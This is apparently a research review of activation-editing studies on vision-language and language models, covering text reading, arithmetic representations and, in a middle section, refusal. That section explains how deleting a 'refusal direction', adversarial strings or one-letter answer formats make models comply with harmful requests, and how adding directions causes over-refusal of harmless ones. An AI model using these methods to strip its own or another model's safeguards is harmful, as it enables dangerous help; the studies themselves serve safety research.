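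Only Qwen3-VL-4B kept nearly all its other abilities, and Steinberg and Gal chose the deletion they reported for it from 14 after seeing the results. Another of the 14, which removed three directions at each of layers 16 to 20, looks even better. It lowered the reading score by 76.3 points, spatial relations by 1 and general questions by 2, and raised counting by 6.9. But a deletion at layer 18 alone, in the middle of that range, lowered the score on general questions by 13 points. The 8-billion-parameter model lost 14 points on general questions under the deletion that had left the 4-billion model intact. Some of these losses may come from the loss of reading itself, since photographs of streets and shops often contain signs that help to answer a question.

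Counting improved in four of the five models. Steinberg and Gal suggest that information about text competes with other visual information for room in the residual stream. But their counting figures are inconsistent. For five directions at layer 19 of Qwen3-VL-4B, one table implies a gain of 4.8 points and another lists 0.2. For three directions at layers 17 to 20, the first implies a gain of 2.1 and the second lists a loss of 3.5. A separate experiment gives some support to the idea of competition. Silencing the 93 heads that attend most selectively to text lowered reading by 8.2 points and raised counting by 5.0, while silencing 93 random heads lowered counting by 6.8 on average.

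InternVL looks like the clear failure. Deleting one direction at layer 2 lowered its reading score by 68.0 points, but also lowered its spatial relations score by 44. Deleting five directions there left it with only 4% on spatial relations, which suggests it could hardly answer at all. Steinberg and Gal conclude that this model's reading is too closely tied to the rest of its vision to be separated.

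Their appendix contains a counterexample. They also edited InternVL at later layers, which they treated as controls because the layers around there matter most in Qwen. Deleting five directions at each of layers 19 to 22 lowered the reading score by 73.2 points, about as much as the early deletions did. Scores fell by only 0.5 points on counting and 3.7 on spatial relations, and rose by 1.0 on general questions. If these figures are right, InternVL's reading is about as separable from its other abilities as Qwen3-VL-4B's, and the failure at layer 2 came from editing too early.

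The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Deleting five directions at layer 20 alone lowered the reading score by 20.6 points, and deleting three at each of layers 17 to 24 lowered it by 29.9, so 73.2 is surprisingly large and may be a misprint. But even the smaller drops contradict the claim that late edits have no effect on this model, and the layer-20 deletion did little harm to anything else.

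### How the picture reaches the language model

Steinberg and Gal attribute the difference between Qwen and the other models to how each connects vision to language. Qwen3-VL uses a design called DeepStack, which adds vectors from three depths of the vision encoder to the language model at its first three layers. Phi-4 and InternVL supply all the visual information at the input. On this account, Phi-4 and InternVL have to extract the text immediately, while it is still mixed with everything else, whereas Qwen can extract it later, in the middle layers.

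The layers in the transfer table fit this account only partly. The smallest Qwen model is most sensitive at layer 26 of 28 on all three datasets, and InternVL's most sensitive layer for infographics is 17. *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2025) provides stronger evidence against it. The researchers showed a model a picture of one word, then replaced the image-token vectors at a single layer with those from a picture of another word. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model that receives the picture at the input, the swap had the most effect at layer 22 of 28, where it changed the answer 92.8% of the time. For counting, the most sensitive layer was around layer 12.

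Shi and colleagues also cut off the last eight layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from the image. The model's score on questions about text in photographs fell from 82.8% to 15.3%, while its scores stayed at about 86% for detecting objects and about 81% on a test of spatial understanding. LLaVA-1.5-7B, another single-stage model, lost most of its ability to read when they cut off the last 16 of its 32 layers, but its object detection stayed intact. So a model that joins vision to language in one step does not necessarily read in its early layers.

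Early and late edits measure different things. At layer 2, the image vectors have barely changed since leaving the vision encoder, so deleting a direction from them can damage everything the model does with the image. By layer 20, the model may already have extracted the objects and their positions, and may need the image vectors mainly for the exact words. This would explain why early edits to InternVL did so much more harm than late ones.

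The design may still matter for another reason. *Multimodal Language Models See Better When They Look Shallower* (2025) found that the deep layers of a vision encoder are essential for reading, while shallow and middle layers work better for counting and locating objects. A model that receives vectors from several depths might therefore represent reading and counting more separately. Testing this would require two models that differ only in how they join vision to language, but Steinberg and Gal's models also differ in their training data and language models.

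### Reading, copying and recognizing words

Steinberg and Gal did not delete a random subspace of the same rank or refit a probe to check whether the text was still there. The lack of a random deletion matters little for Qwen, because five random directions would barely change an activation and the random-box directions already serve a similar purpose. It matters more for InternVL at layer 2. The useful comparison there would be to delete a direction that is unrelated to text but along which the activations vary just as much, since deleting any such direction might blind the model.

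A larger gap is that none of the three control abilities involves copying. To transcribe a sign, a model must find the right characters and reproduce them in order, much as it does when quoting from its written prompt, so the deleted directions might serve both tasks.

Studies of attention heads disagree about how much reading text in images overlaps with processing written text. In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) silenced the 20 heads of Qwen2-VL-7B most involved in reading text in images. The model's score on questions about scanned documents fell from 76.3 to 59.7, while silencing random heads left it at 75.1. Its score on one set of text-only questions fell only from 58.0 to 56.8. Silencing the 20 heads most involved in copying from written text lowered the text-only score more than the document score, to 36.4 and 67.1 respectively.

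In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked models to transcribe all the visible text instead of finding one answer. In the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B, between 13 and 17 of the top 20 reading heads, depending on the material, were also among the top 20 heads for copying from written text. Silencing the reading heads cut the share of a written passage that the model could retrieve from 91% to between 25% and 40%. In Qwen3-VL-2B, silencing 20 heads had no effect on retrieval. Silencing the 27 top heads for plain text lowered it from 100% to 97%, while silencing the 27 for tables lowered it to 41% and the 27 for formulas to 34%. Silencing the heads that reading and copying share did not harm object detection significantly more than silencing random heads. Reading thus seems easier to separate from the rest of vision than from copying. Steinberg and Gal could test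 whether they deleted reading or copying by asking their edited models to repeat words from a written prompt.

A model might also see every letter but fail to recognize the word. In *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied this in Qwen2-VL-72B with a method from brain research. They showed the model pictures of words, scrambled words, faces and objects. They then ranked its units, the internal values that each layer computes while processing a token, by how much more strongly each responded to words than to the other pictures. They set the top units to zero, a few more at a time, until the model scored below 65% at telling real words from invented ones, a threshold based on the scores of human readers. To reach it, they had to zero 6.89% of the units in one type of layer in the language model.

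On new words, the model's score fell by 32 points on a normalized scale. Its score on visual puzzles did not fall significantly, and its score on matching sentences to pictures rose by 10 points. Deleting the same number of random units from the same layers lowered the three scores by 21, 21 and 13 points. This control is essential because so many units were removed, and it supports a selective effect. Deletions in the vision encoder or the attention layers instead hurt the puzzles more than the word test.

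Honarmand and colleagues compare the result to dyslexia. The edited model did significantly worse on real words and on invented words that sound like real ones, such as "beaf", but not on invented words with swapped letters, such as "golve". The drop on swapped-letter words narrowly missed statistical significance, so the contrast is weak.

The model's wrong answers suggest that it could still read. When Honarmand and colleagues showed it the invented word "hus", it spelled the word correctly but said it was English for "husk". Other wrong answers were blank or gibberish, which points to general damage.

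## Is refusal controlled by one direction?

Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with crimes, weapons or abuse. Refusal is the best-known behavior that disappears when researchers delete a direction, and Arditi and colleagues proposed that a single direction controls it. Other researchers have since found more directions with the same effect, kinds of refusal that partly survive the deletion, and a separate direction for judging whether a request is harmful. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers count different things.

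### The original claim

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they mostly complied after the researchers deleted the refusal direction. Adding the direction at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous.

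Deleting the direction had little effect on most general benchmark scores. The table shows how many points each score changed for the largest model of each family. MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, ARC tests science, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods.

| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
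| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Only the TruthfulQA score fell in every model. Arditi and colleagues point out that the benchmark's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what models refuse. But part of the loss came from how Arditi and colleagues estimated the direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained a direction by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing the answers to harmless requests. Across seven models, deleting this direction lowered the TruthfulQA score about 40% less than deleting the difference of averages did.

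In some models, another mechanism can also produce refusal. Llama-2 70B's default instructions include safety guidelines. The edited model gave harmful answers to 4.4% of test requests with these instructions in the prompt, compared with 62.9% without them. For Qwen 72B, including its own default instructions made almost no difference. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggest that the wording of the guidelines doesn't fully explain why the two models differ.

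In the smallest Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues identified the eight attention heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction. A nonsense string that made the model comply also made these heads attend to the string instead of the request, and they then wrote much less along the direction. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that editing the output of only some of the components that write to the residual stream had the same effect as editing the whole stream, so a limited set of components produces the refusal signal.

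### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than safety. A user may ask for a translation without supplying the text, ask a text-only model for a drawing, or ask the model about its childhood. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or policy, two concern things the model cannot do, and two concern unclear or unanswerable requests. The last is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request that sounds dangerous.

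In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Only 18 of the 55 pairs in Joad and colleagues' table are between 0.4 and 0.6, the range they call typical, while 26 are higher and 11 are lower. Most of the highest values are between safety categories. Directions computed from fresh samples of the same category had similarities of 0.95 or more, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences.

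A cosine near 0.5 is hard to interpret, however. Joad and colleagues computed ten of the 11 directions by subtracting the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. If three averages were perpendicular vectors of equal length, subtracting one from the other two would give two differences with a cosine of exactly 0.5, even though the averages had nothing in common. The direction also depends on the estimation method. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared refusals with wrong answers in one small model and found a cosine of only 0.46 between the difference of averages and the direction a probe learned from the same contrast.

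Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the models responded to 100 prompts they should refuse and 100 they should answer. They had chosen the prompts so that each unedited model refused half of each group. In Gemma, adding any of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92% in both groups. The results for Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B were similar, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and none in Qwen.

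This similarity is partly a ceiling effect. At a lower strength in Gemma, the four non-safety directions made the model refuse 47% to 71% of harmless prompts, while the other seven made it refuse 96% to 100%. The directions also changed the reasons Gemma gave for refusing harmful requests. Gemma always cited its own nature or limits with the direction from questions that treat the model as human, whereas 88% of its refusals cited harm or ethics with the direction from requests for help with crimes. The pattern was weaker in the other two models, which cited harm or ethics most often even with the direction from questions that treat the model as human.

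Deleting a direction separates the categories more clearly. After Joad and colleagues deleted a safety direction from Gemma, it still refused 34% to 45% of the non-safety prompts it had refused before, but at most 15% in any other category. The non-safety figures for Llama and Qwen were 11% to 49%, but these are harder to interpret because Joad and colleagues chose the prompts based on what Gemma refuses. Still, the deletion also removed more than half of Gemma's non-safety refusals, so safety and non-safety refusals must have something in common.

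Joad and colleagues also report that deleting one direction, computed from a mixture of all 11 categories, removes most refusals: 81.1% in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen. Their detailed results support a weaker claim. The table shows the percentage of refusals that each deletion removed on the same set of prompts.

| Source of the deleted direction | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
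| One safety dataset, first sample | 1.8 | 14.1 | 12.5 |
| Same dataset, second sample | 75.8 | 60.5 | 87.1 |
| Equal mixture of all 11 categories, average of five draws | 45.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 |
| Selected prompts from all 11 categories, average of five draws | 78.9 | 65.5 | 51.4 |

The 87.1% for Qwen comes from a single safety dataset, and the other two published figures match the best draw of selected prompts. The equal mixture removed less than half of the refusals on average. In Gemma, two directions from the same dataset differ by 74 points depending on the choice of prompts. Joad and colleagues treat the poor results of most single-category directions as evidence that refusal has several components, but the method of choosing prompts could explain much of this.

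The direction from the second sample is more informative because it worked well in all three models. In Gemma, it removed 95.7% of refusals in the safety cluster, which includes over-refusal, but only 25.0% of other refusals. The corresponding figures were 64.5% and 53.3% in Llama, and 92.4% and 75.7% in Qwen. So non-safety refusals seem to use a largely separate mechanism in Gemma, but share much more of it with safety refusals in Llama and Qwen.

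### Cones of refusal directions

Even refusals on safety grounds have more than one effective direction. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for sets of directions in which every member makes the model comply when deleted and refuse when added. They found cones. A cone with perpendicular basis vectors b₁ to b_k contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_k b_k

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive.

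The decision to refuse may occupy fewer than k dimensions. Suppose a harmful request produces the activation h = (3, 3), and the later layers refuse whenever the two entries add up to more than 4. The sum is 6, so the network refuses. Deleting the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 3), and deleting (0, 1) leaves (3, 0). Both reduce the sum to 3, so the network complies. Deleting any direction between these two also makes it comply. For example, deleting (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.48, −0.36), with a sum of 0.12. The cone therefore has two dimensions, even though the later layers respond only to the sum. The direction (1, −1)/√2 lies outside the cone because it requires a negative λ. Deleting it changes nothing, since the activation has no component along it.

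Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and deleted them one at a time. In cones with more dimensions, deleting a sampled direction more often failed to stop the model from refusing, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the results worsened significantly beyond four dimensions. One possible reason is that small models have narrower residual streams. The smallest Qwen model they tested has 1,536 entries in its residual stream, while the largest has 5,120.

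They also showed that perpendicular directions need not be independent. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of averages, but deleting either one weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if deleting one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions nearly met this condition and still disabled refusal more often than random directions did, though each new one they found was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting four of them together removed more refusals than deleting the difference of averages.

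Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. The evidence suggests several signals, but these may all contribute to one decision. In the two-entry example, deleting (1, 0) leaves the second entry at 3, so neither signal depends on the other, but both add to the same sum, so deleting both lowers it further. The search may also have missed mechanisms, since it trained every direction on the same target answers, which Wollschläger and colleagues generated using the difference of averages.

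The model may also not normally use a trained direction, as Makelov and colleagues showed with dormant pathways. Wollschläger and colleagues addressed this by searching for strings of text that weaken one of the independent directions. The strings made the model comply 36% of the time, about as often as deleting the direction did. However, the search also rewarded compliance directly, so weakening the direction may not have caused the compliance.

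Wang (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, looks for the smallest number of dimensions needed to control a behavior reliably. One dimension is enough for safety refusal, though several distinct directions control it about equally well. For refusal in general contexts, even five dimensions were not enough. Over-refusal also seems more spread out than refusal of harmful requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that it takes substantially more principal components to account for 80% of the variance in over-refusal. This evidence is weaker because, as the experiments on reading showed, a component's share of the variance can be a poor guide to its effect on behavior.

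### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

The contrast that Arditi and colleagues used cannot separate judging a request harmful from deciding to refuse it, because their models refused nearly every harmful request. They acknowledge that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger". To separate judgment from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

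At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, whether or not the model refused. A few tokens later, at the end of the full prompt, they clustered by whether the model refused. Those last few tokens are fixed markers that close the user's turn, and removing them made models refuse much less often. The refusal decision therefore seems to form after the model has represented whether the request is harmful.

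Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone could not distinguish the two. They therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No".

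When asked whether a request to make a cake is harmful, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the correct "Certainly" to "No". If that were a real judgment, it would mean the model now considered bomb-making harmless. The change makes more sense if the refusal direction favors words of refusal, whatever the question. In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may act shallowly, by triggering refusal words.

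Some prompts that trick a model into complying suppress the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal intact. Zhao and colleagues used this harmfulness signal in Qwen2 to identify 75% of the harmful requests that had got past the model through persuasion. Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect unsafe content, identified 17.8%. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left the signal largely unchanged. *HARC* (2026) treats the separation as a weakness and fine-tunes models to link the harmfulness and refusal directions.

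These results imply at least two dimensions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, and probably more than one for harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary with the type of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. We would expect this if many different judgments lead to the same yes-or-no decision.

The two may also develop at different times. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, examined saved versions of a model from different stages of its training. Harmfulness directions from late in pretraining, the initial training on general text, had a modest effect on the finished chat model. Those from the later training that turns the model into an assistant worked much better.

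### Refusal and the ability to answer

Refusal is a disposition rather than an ability, so it is less surprising that one direction can control it. Whatever the reason for refusing, the model either answers or declines, and a single number can represent which. Writing the answer takes knowledge and skills that many layers supply, and deleting the refusal direction leaves these in place. The finding therefore shows that the decision to refuse depends on few directions, but it gives no reason to expect the same of arithmetic or logic.

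The steady benchmark scores fit this account, but they come mostly from questions that models don't refuse. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested both knowledge and refusal on the same 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question both with multiple-choice options and without them. Without the options, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 10% of the time and Qwen3-8B about 1%.

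The models almost never refused multiple-choice questions, even those that Llama refused in most of ten attempts when they were open-ended. Accuracy on these questions was about the same as on the ones Llama never refused. So a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and multiple-choice scores don't measure whether it would refuse the open-ended version. This matters for safeguards in open-weight models because users can modify the models.

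Epifantsev and colleagues also deleted the refusal direction from Llama. The model then refused the open-ended questions less often, but there was almost no change in the probability it gave to the correct letter in the multiple-choice version.

The multiple-choice version also weakened the refusal signal. At layer 11 of Llama, the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended questions that the model usually refused, but 0.035 to 0.038 for the same questions with options. It was about 0.03 for ordinary harmless prompts. In Qwen, the difference between the two question formats was small and uncertain.

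Refusal fell because of the instruction to reply with a single letter, since the answer options alone did not suppress it. In Llama, adding this instruction lowered the probability that the reply would begin like a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. Part of this effect is just the model following the instruction, because a one-letter reply leaves no room to explain a refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues also counted multiple-choice refusals from the first token alone.

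They argue that choosing a letter competes with refusal inside the model. To test this, they silenced the ten attention heads that contribute most to the answer letters in Llama. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal opening rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Silencing random heads in the same layers changed little. Refusal returned only slightly in Llama and not at all in Qwen.

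## Does arithmetic depend on a few directions?

A single number can carry a refusal, but to add, a model has to hold two operands, combine them, and keep the sum until it has written it out. Deleting directions could break arithmetic by removing the operands, the answer, or the operation that computes the answer. Researchers understand how language models represent numbers well enough to tell these cases apart.

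### Numbers as a line and four circles

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examines how each layer of a GPT-2-XL model fine-tuned on addition changes the scores of the possible answers. The scores rose and fell in waves across the possible answers. One layer raised the scores of all even numbers when the answer was even, and another raised the scores of all numbers with the correct last digit. Such patterns are called Fourier features, after the method that splits a signal into waves. The strongest had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

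Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, turned this into a formula for the activation of a number a:

h = C · (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100))

One of the nine entries in brackets is the number itself, which gives a position on a line. The other eight, in pairs, give positions on four circles. The matrix C, fitted to the model's activations, turns them all into a residual-stream vector. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a generalized helix.

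Take the number 27. On the circle with period 10, each step of 1 is a tenth of a turn, or 36°. So 27 sits at 27 × 36° = 972°, which is two full turns plus 252°. Every number ending in 7 lands on the same point, whose coordinates are (−0.31, −0.95). On the circles with periods 2, 5 and 100, 27 sits at 180°, 144° and 97.2°. The nine entries are therefore (27, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.13, 0.99). (The third entry is zero for every whole number, so only eight of them ever vary.)

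To add 48, one rotates each point by the angle of 48:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 48 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 172.8° | 270° | 75 |

Adding the operands' angles gives the angles of their sum, 75. But the model stores coordinates rather than angles, and the coordinates of the sum follow rules such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. These rules multiply coordinates of one operand by coordinates of the other. A weighted sum can't do this multiplication, so the nonlinear parts of the layers must. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the layers where the sum appears, but they could not isolate the multiplication.

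Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the circles make addition more accurate, even though the line alone identifies the number. A straight line fit the number representations of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, almost perfectly. Yet adding positions along that line gave the right sum less than 20% of the time for sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. The circle with period 2 could help because it puts neighboring numbers at opposite points, while the line puts them close together. GPT-J's mistakes are also consistent with the use of circles. More than 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, an error that doesn't change the position on three of the four circles.

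However, a periodic pattern in the activations doesn't show that a model can use it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They then trained an LSTM and a transformer on the same text. The LSTM had the stronger period-10 pattern, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from its number vectors because the vectors for numbers with the same last digit were too scattered. The probe read the last digit well from the transformer's vectors.

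### Deleting the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore tested the helix by changing GPT-J's activations. For example, they would run the model on 61 + 48, replace the activation at the token 61 with the one for 27, and measure how much the model's score for the answer 75 (27 + 48) rose. They repeated this with two approximations of the activation for 27, one from the helix formula and one from nine principal components. The table gives the rise at the best layer for each method.

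| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

The helix reproduced 86% of the effect for addition and 95% for subtraction, but only about two thirds for multiplying by 1.5 and for solving x − a = 0. On division it reached 83%, while the principal components reached 96%. GPT-J's number representations must therefore contain something that the helix leaves out. The missing part must also matter for some easy calculations, because the solution of x − a = 0 is just a.

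Deleting just the helix dimensions from the operand's activation hurt addition about as much as deleting the entire activation. Deleting nine random directions out of 4,096 would barely change the activation, so the number of directions can't explain the damage. But the deletion removes an operand, and GPT-J can't add 27 to anything once the 27 is gone. The same deletion should also hurt tasks other than addition, such as repeating the number or comparing it with another.

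The sum a + b also forms a helix at the last token of the problem. At some layers of GPT-J, a helix with nine entries reproduced the effect of that token's activation better than 27 principal components did. The fit was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, which may combine several methods of addition.

Zhou and colleagues had already tried deleting parts of the answer in a fine-tuned GPT-2-XL that scored 99.7% on addition. Removing all waves with periods above about 10 from the output of every layer lowered this to 5.9%, and removing the shorter waves lowered it to 27.1%. Narrower versions of the two deletions each affected a different aspect of the sum. Without the long waves from the feed-forward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately), answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Without the short waves from the attention layers, answers were off by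 less than 6. These were still large deletions, because each covered every period on one side of the cutoff. Zhou and colleagues also defined the waves by how the output layer scores numbers, and deleting anything that layer uses is almost certain to lower accuracy.

### Twenty-two directions in Gemma

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied a newer model, Gemma4-12B-it, which has 48 layers and 3,840 entries per token. They gave it additions and subtractions with numbers from 0 to 99, either as text or as a picture of the problem. At layer 43, at the last token before the answer, they used gradient descent to learn 22 directions through which they could exchange answers:

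h' = h + R(Rᵀh_d − Rᵀh)

Here the columns of R are the 22 directions, and h might be the activation for 17 + 14 and h_d the activation for 17 + 35. The exchange succeeds only if the model then writes the complete answer, 52. It succeeded 69.3% to 86.2% of the time, depending on the operation and format. Juan and colleagues had tried 16, 22 and 32 directions and kept the smallest number that was at least 90% as successful as 32 in all four conditions. So 22 is a convenient choice and doesn't measure how many directions an answer occupies.

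The helix explains much less in Gemma than in older models. The 11 directions closest to the Fourier pattern recovered about 23% of the effect of the full exchange, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. The other 11 directions in Gemma recovered only about 7%, so most of the effect requires both groups. One reason may be that Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, whereas Llama has a single token for each number up to 999. Just before it answers, Gemma must therefore choose the first digit and keep the second for later.

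Juan and colleagues found that different directions do these two jobs. A choice among ten digits depends on nine differences between output vectors, so they split the subspace into nine directions that contain all its overlap with those differences and 13 that the output layer cannot read. They then set the nine to their values for one answer, say 52, and the 13 to their values for another, say 57. The model wrote the answer from the 13 in 69.2% of cases and the answer from the nine in only 3.7%. The nine directions mainly determine the next digit, and the other 13 hold the number for the digits after it. The 13 showed the same arrangement of numbers when Gemma only had to repeat a number such as 43, so they hold a number whether or not the model had to calculate it.

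These exchanges show that the subspace controls the answer, but not that the model needs it. The earlier network that stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), shows the difference if its answer is the sign of 2h₁ + h₂. When y is 1, changing the first entry to −1 gives −2 + 1 = −1, which reverses the answer, so the first entry controls it. Deleting that entry, by setting it to 0, gives 0 + 1 = 1, and the answer is still right. Gemma could likewise hold a weaker copy of the sum outside the subspace. The exchanges would override that copy, but it would still be available if the subspace were deleted.

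Juan and colleagues report an "ablation" in which they left the digit directions out of the exchange, and its success rate fell from between 70% and 87% to below 1%. Gemma kept its own values along those directions, so it could still give its original answer. Nobody has yet shown whether Gemma can still add after losing all 22 directions.

### From text to images

Subspaces learned on written problems worked poorly on pictures of the same problems. Juan and colleagues used each one to exchange answers between two pictures, so the result depended only on whether pictures use the same directions as text. On a scale where a random subspace scores 0% and one learned on pictures scores 100%, the text subspaces scored 33.4% on average and 30.3% for addition alone. Subspaces learned on pictures did better on text, scoring 57.7%. Switching between addition and subtraction within one format lowered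 the score less, to an average of 77.3%.

Rotation and rescaling raised the average for the same operation across formats from 53.2% to 91.4%. So Gemma arranges numbers in much the same way for both formats, but partly along different directions.

Deleting the text subspace to stop Gemma from doing arithmetic would probably leave much of the information about numbers in pictures intact, and a test on written problems would not reveal this. It is harder to predict how well Gemma would still calculate from pictures, so the deletion has to be tested on pictures too. A deletion can do damage by removing only part of the answer, even though an exchange has to replace all of it to succeed. Both formats also end in the same ten digit tokens, so a deletion could stop Gemma from writing digits in either format without affecting the calculation.

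Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, ran a deletion test of this kind in very small models. They trained one-layer transformers, whose activations have 128 entries per token, to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, counting restarts at 0 after 112, so 60 + 70 = 17. Each model learned to do this in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. For each language, they averaged the activations for each of the 113 answers and found the eight directions along which these averages varied most.

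Deleting one language's eight directions just before the output lowered accuracy in the other language by 98.9 percentage points. Deleting eight directions from a separately trained model lowered it by 0.1 points. Deleting the language's directions before the feed-forward layer still lowered accuracy by 92.8 points, which is better evidence because that layer could have restored the answer. Yet the same answer had almost unrelated activations in the two languages, with an average cosine similarity of 0.015. The languages used different codes within a shared subspace, so one deletion disabled both. In Gemma, text and pictures use a similar code in subspaces that only partly overlap, so deleting the subspace for one is less likely to affect the other.

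Riemenschneider and Frank also tested the Fourier pattern. When they removed the five strongest frequencies from the feed-forward activations, accuracy fell by 98.7 to 99.6 points. Keeping only those frequencies and the mean preserved 94.1% to 100% accuracy. The pattern is therefore necessary and nearly sufficient in these models. However, this test differs from deleting fixed directions, because they used the activations for every possible pair of operands to calculate what to remove.

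### Arithmetic breaks easily

Arithmetic can also collapse when researchers remove entire layers, a much less specific intervention that is commonly used to make models smaller. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested this on 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, with one-digit answers, and checked only the first token of each reply. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy substantially. News summarization stayed mostly stable when they removed single layers.

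Removing a quarter of the layers lowered the average arithmetic score of three models to 29%, compared with 10% for guessing. Fine-tuning recovered only part of the loss. A published version of Llama-3.1-8B with half its layers removed scored 13%, while the original scored 58%, even after its developers trained the smaller model on about 94 billion more tokens.

Arithmetic is easy to disrupt because a small error makes a sum wrong, while a slightly worse summary is still a summary. Many kinds of damage, including removing attention heads, can therefore ruin arithmetic while leaving ordinary language intact. Losing arithmetic when the middle layer is removed doesn't show that the layer contained only arithmetic. Similarly, losing it when a few directions are deleted is, on its own, weak evidence that arithmetic depends on those directions in particular. The control task should be as easy to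 disrupt as arithmetic. Repeating a two-digit number would be a good choice, and so would closing brackets in computer code, which also suffered when Shrestha and colleagues removed layers.

### Where the adding happens

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) separate operands, answer and operation more clearly than other studies do. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to add plain numbers and to answer questions such as which month is six months after August. Like Juan and colleagues, they exchanged values between prompts, but they did so across the model's layers. Subspaces of 8 dimensions were enough for months and weekdays, and 16 for hours and plain addition.

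At the last token of the month questions, the researchers could control each input more than 95% of the time just before the feed-forward part of layer 18. Just after it, control over the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while control over the answer reached nearly 100%. Most of the change from inputs to answer therefore happens in that feed-forward part.

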